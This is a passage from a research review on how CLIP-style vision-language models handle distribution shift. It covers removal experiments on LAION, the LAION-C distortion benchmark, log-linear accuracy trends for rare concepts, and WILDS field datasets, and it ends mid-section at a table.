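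Studies also use "diversity" to mean different things. Ramanujan and colleagues varied how many classes or subclasses their images came from, but not their style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied style in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They added DomainNet's clip art, paintings and other non-photographic styles to a base of captioned photographs while keeping the total size comparable. A CLIP model trained almost only on photographs classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. Adding the other styles, but still no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%, and training on sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%.

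Training on more diverse styles therefore helps with a shift in style, but some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy. Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen sketched. When Kempf and colleagues instead added sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) cites a related finding by Hammoud and colleagues that, in image-only pretraining, more diverse data helped only if they were similar to the data of the later task.

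### The case for method and label quality

In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) argue that the training method matters more than Fang and colleagues concluded. They labeled web images by searching the captions for class names, then compared training on those labels with CLIP's method. Which method produced more robust networks depended on the data. The label-trained networks were sometimes more robust on LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on YFCC. With the same 2.2 million YFCC images, CLIP's method reached 16.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 10.8% under shift, while label training reached 15.1% and 8.4%.

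The kind of labeling error matters too. Feuer and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with labels from two automatic methods, each about 90% correct. Networks trained on labels from a CLIP model averaged 31.8% accuracy under shift, close to the 33.3% with human labels. Those trained on the same number of images with labels from caption searches averaged 27.2%.

A follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), reports that a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labeled images can match the robustness of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The model trained on labels averaged 70.2% accuracy under shift. The comparison covers only 100 classes, and its training images were largely chosen to show those classes, whereas CLIP's training data had to serve for any class a user might name. Still, the result shows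 that a developer with a fixed list of classes does not need web-scale data to do well on these tests.

The paper presents data quantity as the most reliable way to improve robustness, but its results also suggest that the mix of sources matters. Trained on about 1.2 million images from Flickr, LAION and other sources, the network averaged 65.5% accuracy under shift. Trained on ImageNet's similarly sized standard training set, it averaged only 50.5%, although it was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (95.6% against 90.8%). Adding the much larger version of ImageNet, for roughly ten times as many images, raised the average under shift only to 53.8%.

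The network's design also made a large difference. Among networks trained on the standard ImageNet data, VGG-16, a design from 2014, scored 25.1% on sketches, and the newer VOLO scored 55.0%. These figures measure accuracy under shift rather than effective robustness, so part of the difference may just reflect a better classifier. Feuer and colleagues say the gains were out of proportion to those on ordinary pictures, and that some recent designs no longer follow the old linear trend between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under shift.

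There are also theoretical reasons to expect CLIP's training method to improve robustness. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how contrasting captioned images can lead a network to learn more varied features of a class, and how details in the captions of one class can help it learn another. Kempf and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Training on more styles made label-trained classifiers more robust too, but CLIP models trained on the same mixes were still more robust. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason, but did not test this separately.

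### How far "data, not method" holds

The slogan is about effective robustness, but most developers also care about accuracy, which changes to the training method clearly improve. *ITO* (2026), which modifies how a model trains on image-text pairs, raised average zero-shot accuracy on 26 tests above CLIP's with every training dataset tested. The gain was 5.6 points with the smallest dataset (about 3 million pairs) and 2.4 points with the largest (about a billion). *AspectCLIP* (2026) changes the training objective and reports better scores on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Neither result shows whether effective robustness improved or whether accuracy under shift rose only as much as standard accuracy predicts.

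*InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026) scores each image-text pair by its likely influence on a target task. Removing the top-scoring 10% of a small web collection and retraining a CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 9.2%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 15.0%. A small part of the data can evidently matter far more than the rest. But the score favors pairs that resemble the target task, in this case ImageNet, so the experiment is better evidence about fitting a known task than about preparing for an unknown shift.

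Experiments with language models suggest that training data matters for them too. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models, plotting each model's prediction error on general text against its error on test questions. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially. Changing the network design or how the text was split into tokens moved it little, and changing model size or training settings hardly moved it at all. The networks the researchers trained themselves were small, with about 420 million parameters. The tests also did not use matched pairs of familiar and shifted data, so the results are evidence more about transfer between tasks than about robustness to a shift.

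Fang and colleagues call CLIP's training data more diverse, but their experiments compare whole collections that differ in style, subject, viewpoint and much else, so they do not isolate which difference made CLIP robust. The simplest explanation is that the web already contained the kinds of pictures used in the tests. Fang and colleagues also give language an indirect role, because captions let OpenAI train on hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them. CLIP's method may therefore have been necessary in practice for assembling the data, even if the same images with good labels would have produced a similarly robust model.

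## Removal experiments: taking the shifted images out of the training data

If CLIP recognizes sketches only because it trained on sketches, it should do badly on them after training on photographs alone. Researchers can test this by removing the sketches from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Because OpenAI's training images are private, these experiments use a public substitute, LAION-400M.

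The results of removal experiments depend on which images researchers remove. A research group in Tübingen chose the images in two different ways, a year apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Removing images that resemble the test images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that about 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a near duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. They then matched each test sketch to its most similar LAION image, measuring similarity as the cosine similarity between the outputs of a CLIP image encoder. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match was fairly distant (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a nearly identical match.

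A typical, easy sketch is also likely to have more lookalikes on the web, so this correlation does not show that the similar images cause the higher accuracy. Deleting the lookalikes is a better test. To save computing time, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed redundant images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million and hardly changed accuracy. They then added ImageNet's training images and pruned the combined set.

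1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every web image that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images and test it.

For each test picture, the pruned collection contains no image closer than the closest one in ImageNet, so the new model has no advantage of this kind over a model trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in percent.

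| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images that closely resembled the test sketches lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. Removing images similar to those in each of the other four test sets (ImageNet's own, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet) took out fewer than 400,000 images each time and made little difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similar training images could not be the main reason for CLIP's accuracy, and that CLIP must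 be learning more general features from a large and diverse dataset.

They also pointed out that the method doesn't remove a whole style. If a test picture is a sketch of a dog, pruning removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of other animals and objects. To remove them all, they would have needed a classifier that could find every sketch, and they were unsure what should count as one. A tattoo might count, and so might a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

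### Removing every drawing and painting

A year later, the group built such a classifier. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes duplicates of test images from domain contamination, where the training data contains the kind of image that is supposed to be new in the test. A training set without duplicates can still contain millions of sketches.

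One member of the team labeled 19,000 random web images as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages and images made up mainly of text counted as ambiguous. When two colleagues relabeled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

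The researchers then fine-tuned a CLIP network on 13,000 of the labels and set its threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted as photographs really were photographs. At this threshold, the network accepted only 41% of the photographs in the validation set, but with 200 million images to choose from, the researchers still collected 57 million photographs, which make up LAION-Natural. With a second classifier, based on the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues had used to split their test sets, they collected 16 million renditions.

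The test sets needed cleaning as well. In a hand-labeled sample of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. Of 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting set, 101 were photographs. A model trained only on photographs would get undeserved credit for these, so the researchers filtered them out.

Finally, they trained CLIP models of the same design on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives the models' average percent accuracy on five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

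| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural (photographs only) | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |

The model loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. It does slightly better on photographs than the model trained on the random sample, so it isn't a worse classifier in general. Replacing some of the photographs in LAION-Natural with clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy. This test was needed because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks, and these could have accounted for part of the difference.

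LAION-Natural probably contains some images that are not clear photographs. An error rate of 2% would leave about a million of them. Any renditions among these would have helped the model, so 17.81%, if anything, overestimates what a model can learn about renditions from photographs alone.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. On most of the rendition test sets, the photographs-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate at every size as the model trained on an equally large random sample. On photographs, the ratio was around 1 or higher. Because the ratio was stable across sizes, they expect the same result for larger training sets.

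As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested this at a larger scale. The largest run used a seventh as many images as the original CLIP, and newer models train on billions. The best newer encoders score about 95% on ImageNet-R. If the ratio of 0.4 still held for them, a counterpart trained only on photographs would score about 38%, but extrapolating that far is risky.

### Why the two experiments disagree

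Counts from the new classifier also explained the earlier result. At least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned collection, more than 11 million, were renditions. Pruning had removed the sketches most like the test pictures, but the model could still learn what sketches look like from millions of others. Its 44.8% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore weak evidence of how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen. The pruning experiment does show that CLIP can manage without close matches to the test pictures, a weaker but still useful kind of generalization.

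Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP managed this by recombining subjects and styles. A model trained on photographs of tortoises and sketches of other subjects may be able to recognize a sketched tortoise. In their own, much smaller experiments, this sometimes failed almost completely. They trained CLIP on several styles, including DomainNet's crude Quickdraw doodles, but left some classes out of the doodles. The model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had seen in every other style. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with the other styles than those styles shared among themselves. The model seems to have learned doodles as a separate task, so what it had learned about a class from photographs did not carry over.

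Models still learn something about renditions from photographs, though far less efficiently than from renditions themselves. Random guessing among hundreds of classes would score below 1%, far less than 17.81%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Domain contamination by renditions also does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On the photographs of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered web images. Other contamination might explain this, since the web also contains many photographs with odd viewpoints and cluttered scenes. But these are much harder to remove, because it is harder to decide whether a photograph belongs to the "domain" of ImageNet-A than whether a picture is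 a drawing.

Retraining CLIP without a given style is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an existing CLIP model forget one. They trained it until a classifier could hardly tell its internal responses to DomainNet's pictures from its responses to random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Compared with a model that had only the ordinary training, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches and from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art. But accuracy also fell on ImageNet, from 52.0% to 48.8%, and the model still recognized too many sketches to have forgotten them, clearly. The result points in the same direction as the retraining experiment but is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

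Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The fine-tuned model did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between difference and performance. Their measure of difference combines the look of the images with the class names. Differences in class names alone had a correlation of −0.61 with performance, while differences in the look of the images alone had almost none (−0.10). Unfamiliar categories may therefore have mattered more here than unfamiliar styles.

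### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to keep the training data unchanged and create test images that the web is unlikely to contain, so that even the largest models can be tested without retraining. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this for synthetic shifts. The usual test of such shifts, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression artifacts to ImageNet's pictures. These distortions were new to models trained on ImageNet, but web collections contain many blurred and badly compressed images.

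LAION-C uses six stranger distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar color.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the color channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other pictures.
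- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair.

To check that the distortions were unusual, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a network computes from them. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C's distortions are therefore further from typical web images than ImageNet-C's, but the web still contains some examples of them, such as photo mosaics and glitch art.

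The distortions made models much less accurate. One large vision transformer, pretrained with CLIP on two billion images and then trained further on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but only about 57% of the distorted ones. Fine-tuning the same model on other pictures with the same distortions raised its average accuracy to about 88%, so the distortions had not destroyed the information needed for classification.

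People also found these pictures hard. Nineteen students in a vision laboratory saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Their average accuracy was 47.0%, and the best student averaged 55.2%. The best model, a version of the vision transformer EVA, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The table gives the accuracy of the best model and the best student for each distortion, in percent.

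| Distortion | Best model | Best student | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

On the first three distortions, the best models and the best students are about equal. The models' overall lead comes from the other three, and at least part of that lead may be due to spurious correlations. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models then rely on whatever background is still visible. The size of the lead also depends on the benchmark's design, since the researchers chose the distortions and adjusted their strengths after trying them on models and people.

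LAION-C is still good evidence that large models have some ability outside their training data. However, its shifts are synthetic, so the result may not carry over to natural ones. The photographs come from the same source as ImageNet's training set, so only the distortion is unfamiliar. A new hospital or camera may change much more about the images.

Models can also fail on alterations that are common on the web. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the pictures in two question sets and tested four families of models that answer questions about images (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma). The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortions such as stretching the picture unevenly. A mild blur, like a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by about 8 points on average on one question set, more than many alterations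 that look far worse to people. Resized and blurry pictures are common online, so having them in the training data does not seem to be enough to make a model robust to them.

### Whether coverage is enough

Someone who needs to sort a million drawings has no reason to care whether CLIP generalizes to drawings or learned from them. From this point of view, domain contamination is the main benefit of web-scale data for users, even though it makes generalization harder for researchers to measure. The experiments support this view for any shift that people can name and collect examples of. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions removed most of the errors they had caused.

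Coverage has to mean more than having similar images in the training data, though. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on several styles of image and tested them on a style left out of the fine-tuning. The similarity of a test picture to its closest match in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. How closely the model had matched the picture with its correct class name before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-matched pictures and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. This is partly to be expected, because a model that places a picture far from its correct label is already likely to get it wrong. But fine-tuning was supposed to correct such errors, and every method tested did poorly on these pictures. Newer methods did very well on the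 pictures that pretraining had already matched correctly, but no better than older methods on the poorly matched ones.

A more basic objection is that nobody can collect images of something that has not happened yet. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call a use of a model open-ended if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts in advance. They argue that a method whose coverage is fixed at design time, for instance by the range of its training data, cannot cover such a use. To make this precise, they define the inputs that a model could handle after any practical adjustment of its parameters:

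*R*<sub>*ε*</sub>(Θ) = {*x* : for some *θ*′ in Θ, the expected loss on *x* is at most *ε*}.

Here Θ is the set of parameter settings that developers could reach from the current model by training or adaptation, and *ε* is the largest error a user will tolerate. They argue that there will always be inputs for which no setting in Θ keeps the error within *ε*, such as questions about events after training or about private documents. No adjustment can supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the data used to adjust it. They accept that larger models keep improving on many shifts, but a larger model does not know next year's facts either. They propose a system that detects unfamiliar inputs and then looks something up, uses a tool, checks its answer or declines to answer. They concede that such systems can fail in new ways, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can build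 up over several steps.

This argument is convincing for missing facts but weaker for unfamiliar appearances, because a model needs no new facts to recognize a dog in a new style of drawing. Models can also go beyond the range of their training data, as LAION-C and the remaining 17.81% on renditions both show. How far they can go has to be measured for each shift, and for most natural shifts, nobody has run the removal experiment needed to do this.

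A score of 95% on ImageNet-R is good evidence that a model will handle other drawings, cartoons and toys like those on the web. It is much weaker evidence about kinds of image that the web lacks, because the model may have reached that score without generalizing. Coverage could prepare a model for the long tail if the training data contain enough examples of each rare situation, but by definition it cannot prepare a model for a black swan.

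## Counting concepts: accuracy on things that are rare in the training data

A web collection may contain millions of pictures of dogs and only a hundred of a particular snake. Whether it prepares a model for rare concepts depends on how much the model can learn from those hundred pictures. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this by counting how often thousands of concepts appear in training data and comparing the counts with models' accuracy on those concepts. Accuracy was higher by a roughly fixed amount for each tenfold increase in examples.

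### How the counting works

The 4,029 concepts came from 27 test datasets: 17 for classification, two for matching images with captions and eight for generating images from text. In the classification sets a concept is a class name, such as "goldfish", and in the others it is a noun from a caption or prompt. Udandarao and colleagues searched for the concepts in five pretraining collections, the largest being LAION-400M, and tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. They counted each concept in three steps.

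1. Find every caption that contains the concept's name. If the name has several words, the caption must contain all of them.
2. Find every image that shows the concept, using RAM++, a network that tags pictures from a given list. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each concept to help it.
3. Count the image-caption pairs that turned up in both searches.

The third step matters because many captions don't describe the picture. In YFCC, the Flickr collection, 36% of pairs had an image and caption that shared no concept.

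### What more accuracy costs

Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts with similar counts and plotted each group's average accuracy against the count on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a line,

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent for four of the CLIP models, by the number of examples of the concept. CC-3M and CC-12M are collections of about 3 and 12 million captioned images.

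| Training data and image network | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

For ViT-B/32, the smaller of the two networks trained on LAION-400M, a line fitted to the network's four groups gives an accuracy of about 54% for a concept with 100 examples and a gain of about 6 points for each tenfold increase. The first 6-point gain therefore requires 900 more examples, the next 9,000 and the third 90,000. Doubling the examples adds less than 2 points. If the line continued, 90% accuracy would require more than 60 million examples, about a sixth of the collection. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the steps between the groups grow (4, 5 and 9 points), but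 even a much smaller number would be unattainable for most rare things.

A developer who simply collects more of the web needs even more data, because ten times as many pictures of one snake would require ten times as many pictures of everything else.

The same trend appeared with different prompts, with two other training methods, and in matching images with captions. It was weaker for image generators, where human ratings did not follow it consistently.

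Udandarao and colleagues ran two controls. The first tested whether common concepts do better only because the training data contain near copies of their test images. It used a model trained on LAION data without the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's validation images, the kind of removal that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had introduced. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data. In the second control, the trend also held in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million artificially generated images and captions with a different mix of concepts. The second control is more informative because a concept's frequency in that collection has less to do with how common it is on the web.

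### A test made of rare concepts

A concept that is rare in one web collection is usually rare in the others. Correlations between the concept counts of four collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test, called "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the wormsnake, the tropical kingbird and the Airbus A310. They found its roughly 130,000 photographs online, restricted them to dates after January 2023 and checked them by hand. The median concept had 97.5 examples in LAION-400M, close to the 100 used in the worked example.

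All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. One of OpenAI's models scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the rare concepts. The best model, a large network trained on a heavily filtered web collection, scored 83.4% and 71.9%. Among the higher-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 points on "Let It Wag!", so the gap was narrowing. But ImageNet accuracy did not fully predict accuracy on the rare concepts. A model trained on a different collection, WebLI, matched the best model's ImageNet accuracy but scored 67.3% on the rare concepts.

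These scores also allow a rough check of the log-linear trend. They include three network designs trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B, which is about five times larger. The larger dataset raised their scores on rare concepts by 4.4, 5.1 and 8.9 points, while the line in the worked example predicts about 4.

Scores from 2026 show that developers can do as well with much less computing. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.0% for a ViT-B/16 network. OpenAI's CLIP of the same design scores 37.9% and took more than 30 times as much computing to train. HQ-CLIP, a recent model trained on machine-written captions, scores 38.2%. But Udandarao and colleagues measured 56.6% for another ViT-B/16 network in 2024, so 52.0% is not a record even for a network of this size.

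Developers usually test general multimodal models on other collections. *WorldVQA* (2026) tests whether they can name things in pictures, from common objects to rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 47.4%, and according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent on basic visual entity recognition*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 28%. All the models were overconfident when wrong, which matters more for safety than the scores, because users can't rely on a model to signal when its answer may be wrong. Newer models score higher, with a best result of 58.1 on LLM Reference's leaderboard for the test. The overall scores combine common and rare things, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

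Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, tested 37 image-text models on 560 unusual concepts, some of them recent, fictional or specific to one culture. A picture counted as recognized if it matched the right phrase better than about 95% of ordinary pictures matched any of the test's phrases. On the harder half of the test, average recognition rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 48.4% for those from 2022, but only to 52.4% for those from 2025. This plateau is less discouraging than it looks, because the harder pictures were chosen for being ones that an OpenAI CLIP model from 2021 matched poorly with their labels. Choosing them this way puts similar models from 2021 at a disadvantage, and it probably also selects pictures with wrong labels, which no model should match.

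### Common names and retrieved examples

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted concepts by a different method and found a similar relation. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name and searched LAION's captions for all of them. They then used another language model to discard captions about other things, such as Tiger Woods or tiger sharks when the concept was the tiger. CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake.

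Attempts to balance the data had not removed the long tail. MetaCLIP, an open attempt to reproduce CLIP's data collection, allowed at most 20,000 images for each search phrase, which limited common subjects such as dogs but added no images of rare ones such as night snakes. More than half of the phrases had fewer than 50 images.

Parashar and colleagues tried two remedies that need no new data. The first replaces each class name with its most common synonym in the captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". "ATM" is about ten times as frequent in LAION. The second searches the captions for any synonym of the class name, retrieves up to 500 training images per class, trains a new last layer on them, and combines it with the zero-shot classifier. The table gives average accuracies in percent on nine datasets for a model trained on LAION-400M. "Rare" means the least frequent fifth of the classes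 in each dataset.

| Method | Other classes | Rare classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts | 65.7 | 52.5 | 13.2 |
| Most common names | 67.8 | 56.9 | 10.9 |
| Retrieved examples | 72.5 | 56.0 | 16.5 |

Using common names raised accuracy on the rare classes by 4.4 points, twice the gain on the others. Only the names changed, while the network and images stayed the same, so some of the earlier failures were due to the names rather than the images. But the extra gain for rare classes comes from a single dataset, EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. It has ten classes, so only two count as rare, and their accuracy rose by 18 points. On the other eight datasets, common names added about 2.5 points for both rare and frequent classes.

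Retrieval raised accuracy on both frequent and rare classes but widened the gap between them, because the retrieved images come from the same long-tailed collection. On aircraft, it added 15.5 points for the more frequent types and 1.6 for the rarest. For two of EuroSAT's classes, LAION had at most one image to retrieve.

Systems that look up facts to answer questions have a similar weakness. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes one that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia. It was right 74.3% of the time about subjects whose articles had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% of the time about those with fewer than 100. In a hand-checked sample of its errors, 26% concerned subjects missing from the reference collection. Without web search, the models in *Worldwide LiveVQA* did little better than chance on subjects too new to be in any training set. Searching the live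 web helps, but accuracy with search was nearly twice as high in English as in other languages, so the web's imbalance between languages still affects the results.

### Whether rarity is the cause

Udandarao and colleagues' main result is a correlation, and rare concepts may be hard for reasons other than their rarity. Many of the concepts in "Let It Wag!" are bird species or aircraft variants, which most people could not tell apart either. The researchers also average results across datasets of very different difficulty.

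Comparing classes within one dataset reduces this problem. On that comparison, rarity seems to matter a great deal for some kinds of thing and hardly at all for others. In Parashar and colleagues' results with OpenAI's prompts, accuracy on the rarest fifth of bird species was 29 points lower than on the rest. The difference was 19 points for flowers, about 10 for ImageNet and aircraft, and 4 for breeds of cat and dog. For foods, accuracy was 2 points higher on the rare classes than on the common ones. Textures showed no clear trend, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

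The counts also contain errors. The larger LAION-400M network was 60.4% accurate on concepts with a count of zero, slightly better than on those with 1 to 10 examples. Its training data probably included many of these concepts under other names, since a caption that says "ATM" does not count toward "cash machine". Random errors of this kind usually make a trend look flatter than it is, so the true effect of frequency could be larger than measured.

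The best evidence that rarity is a cause comes from changing the frequencies. Liang and colleagues sorted the training images into 50,000 clusters by appearance and drew from cluster *i* a number of images

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *T* *c*<sub>i</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / Σ*c*<sub>j</sub><sup>*α*</sup>,

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the cluster's size and *T* the total wanted. With *α* = 1 this is ordinary random sampling, and with *α* = 0 every cluster contributes equally. They used 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times larger than another supplied only about four times as many images. Compared with random sampling from the same collection, accuracy on "Let It Wag!" rose from 36.2% to 46.5%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that choosing training batches for variety helps most on long-tailed tests.

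Rare images were repeated more often and common ones less often, with no new images added. A developer can therefore gain about 10 points on rare concepts without collecting the extra data that the log-linear trend implies. By contrast, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multimodal models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes sampling prominent subjects more heavily than obscure ones. This is reasonable if most users ask about prominent subjects, but it does not prepare a model for rare ones.

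Larger models raise accuracy without clearly changing the slope. Udandarao and colleagues left open whether size affects it. In the first table, the larger LAION-400M network beats the smaller one by 12.5 points on the rarest concepts and by 11.7 on the most frequent. The gain is about what a hundredfold increase in examples would bring, but rare concepts remain about as far behind. This compares only two networks, both from before 2024. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), a test of visual knowledge, larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemini families also scored higher, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.1%. However, the test does not sort its questions by rarity.

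Counts of single concepts also miss rare combinations of common concepts. Stop signs and shirts are both common on the web, but stop signs printed on shirts are rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two concepts share a caption in LAION-400M than their separate frequencies would predict. On generated pictures of such pairs, CLIP's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, with a difference of 18 points between the least and most usual pairs. Collecting examples of every rare combination is much harder than doing so for every rare object, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts.

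## Field data from wildlife, satellites, hospitals and surveys: where pretraining helped little

Satellite images, microscope slides and camera-trap photographs are scarce on the web, and few captions describe what an expert would see in them. These fields are therefore a harder test of web-scale pretraining than drawings of ImageNet's objects. In most of them, with pathology the main exception, pretraining raised scores on both familiar and new data but left the gap between them about as large as before.

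### How WILDS measures the loss

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose the WILDS datasets. They required a large drop in performance, a shift that matched real use of the model, and training data that offered some basis for learning to handle the shift. For example, iWildCam's training photographs come from more than 200 cameras, and each photograph is labeled with its camera, so a model could in principle learn which features of a picture depend on the camera and which on the animal.

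Such a drop is easy to measure wrongly. A model that finds wheat heads in photographs might do worse in a new country because the fields look unfamiliar, or because the wheat grows more densely there and the heads are harder to tell apart. To separate these causes, Koh and colleagues tested two models on the same images where they could, as with FMoW. The ID score comes from a model trained partly on images from the test domains, and the OOD score from a model trained without them. For iWildCam, they compared scores on photographs from new cameras with scores on held-out photographs from the training cameras, which is reasonable because they had split the cameras at random. They did the same for Camelyon17, but with only five hospitals, part of that drop could come from harder slides.

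| Dataset | What is new in the test | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | cameras | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
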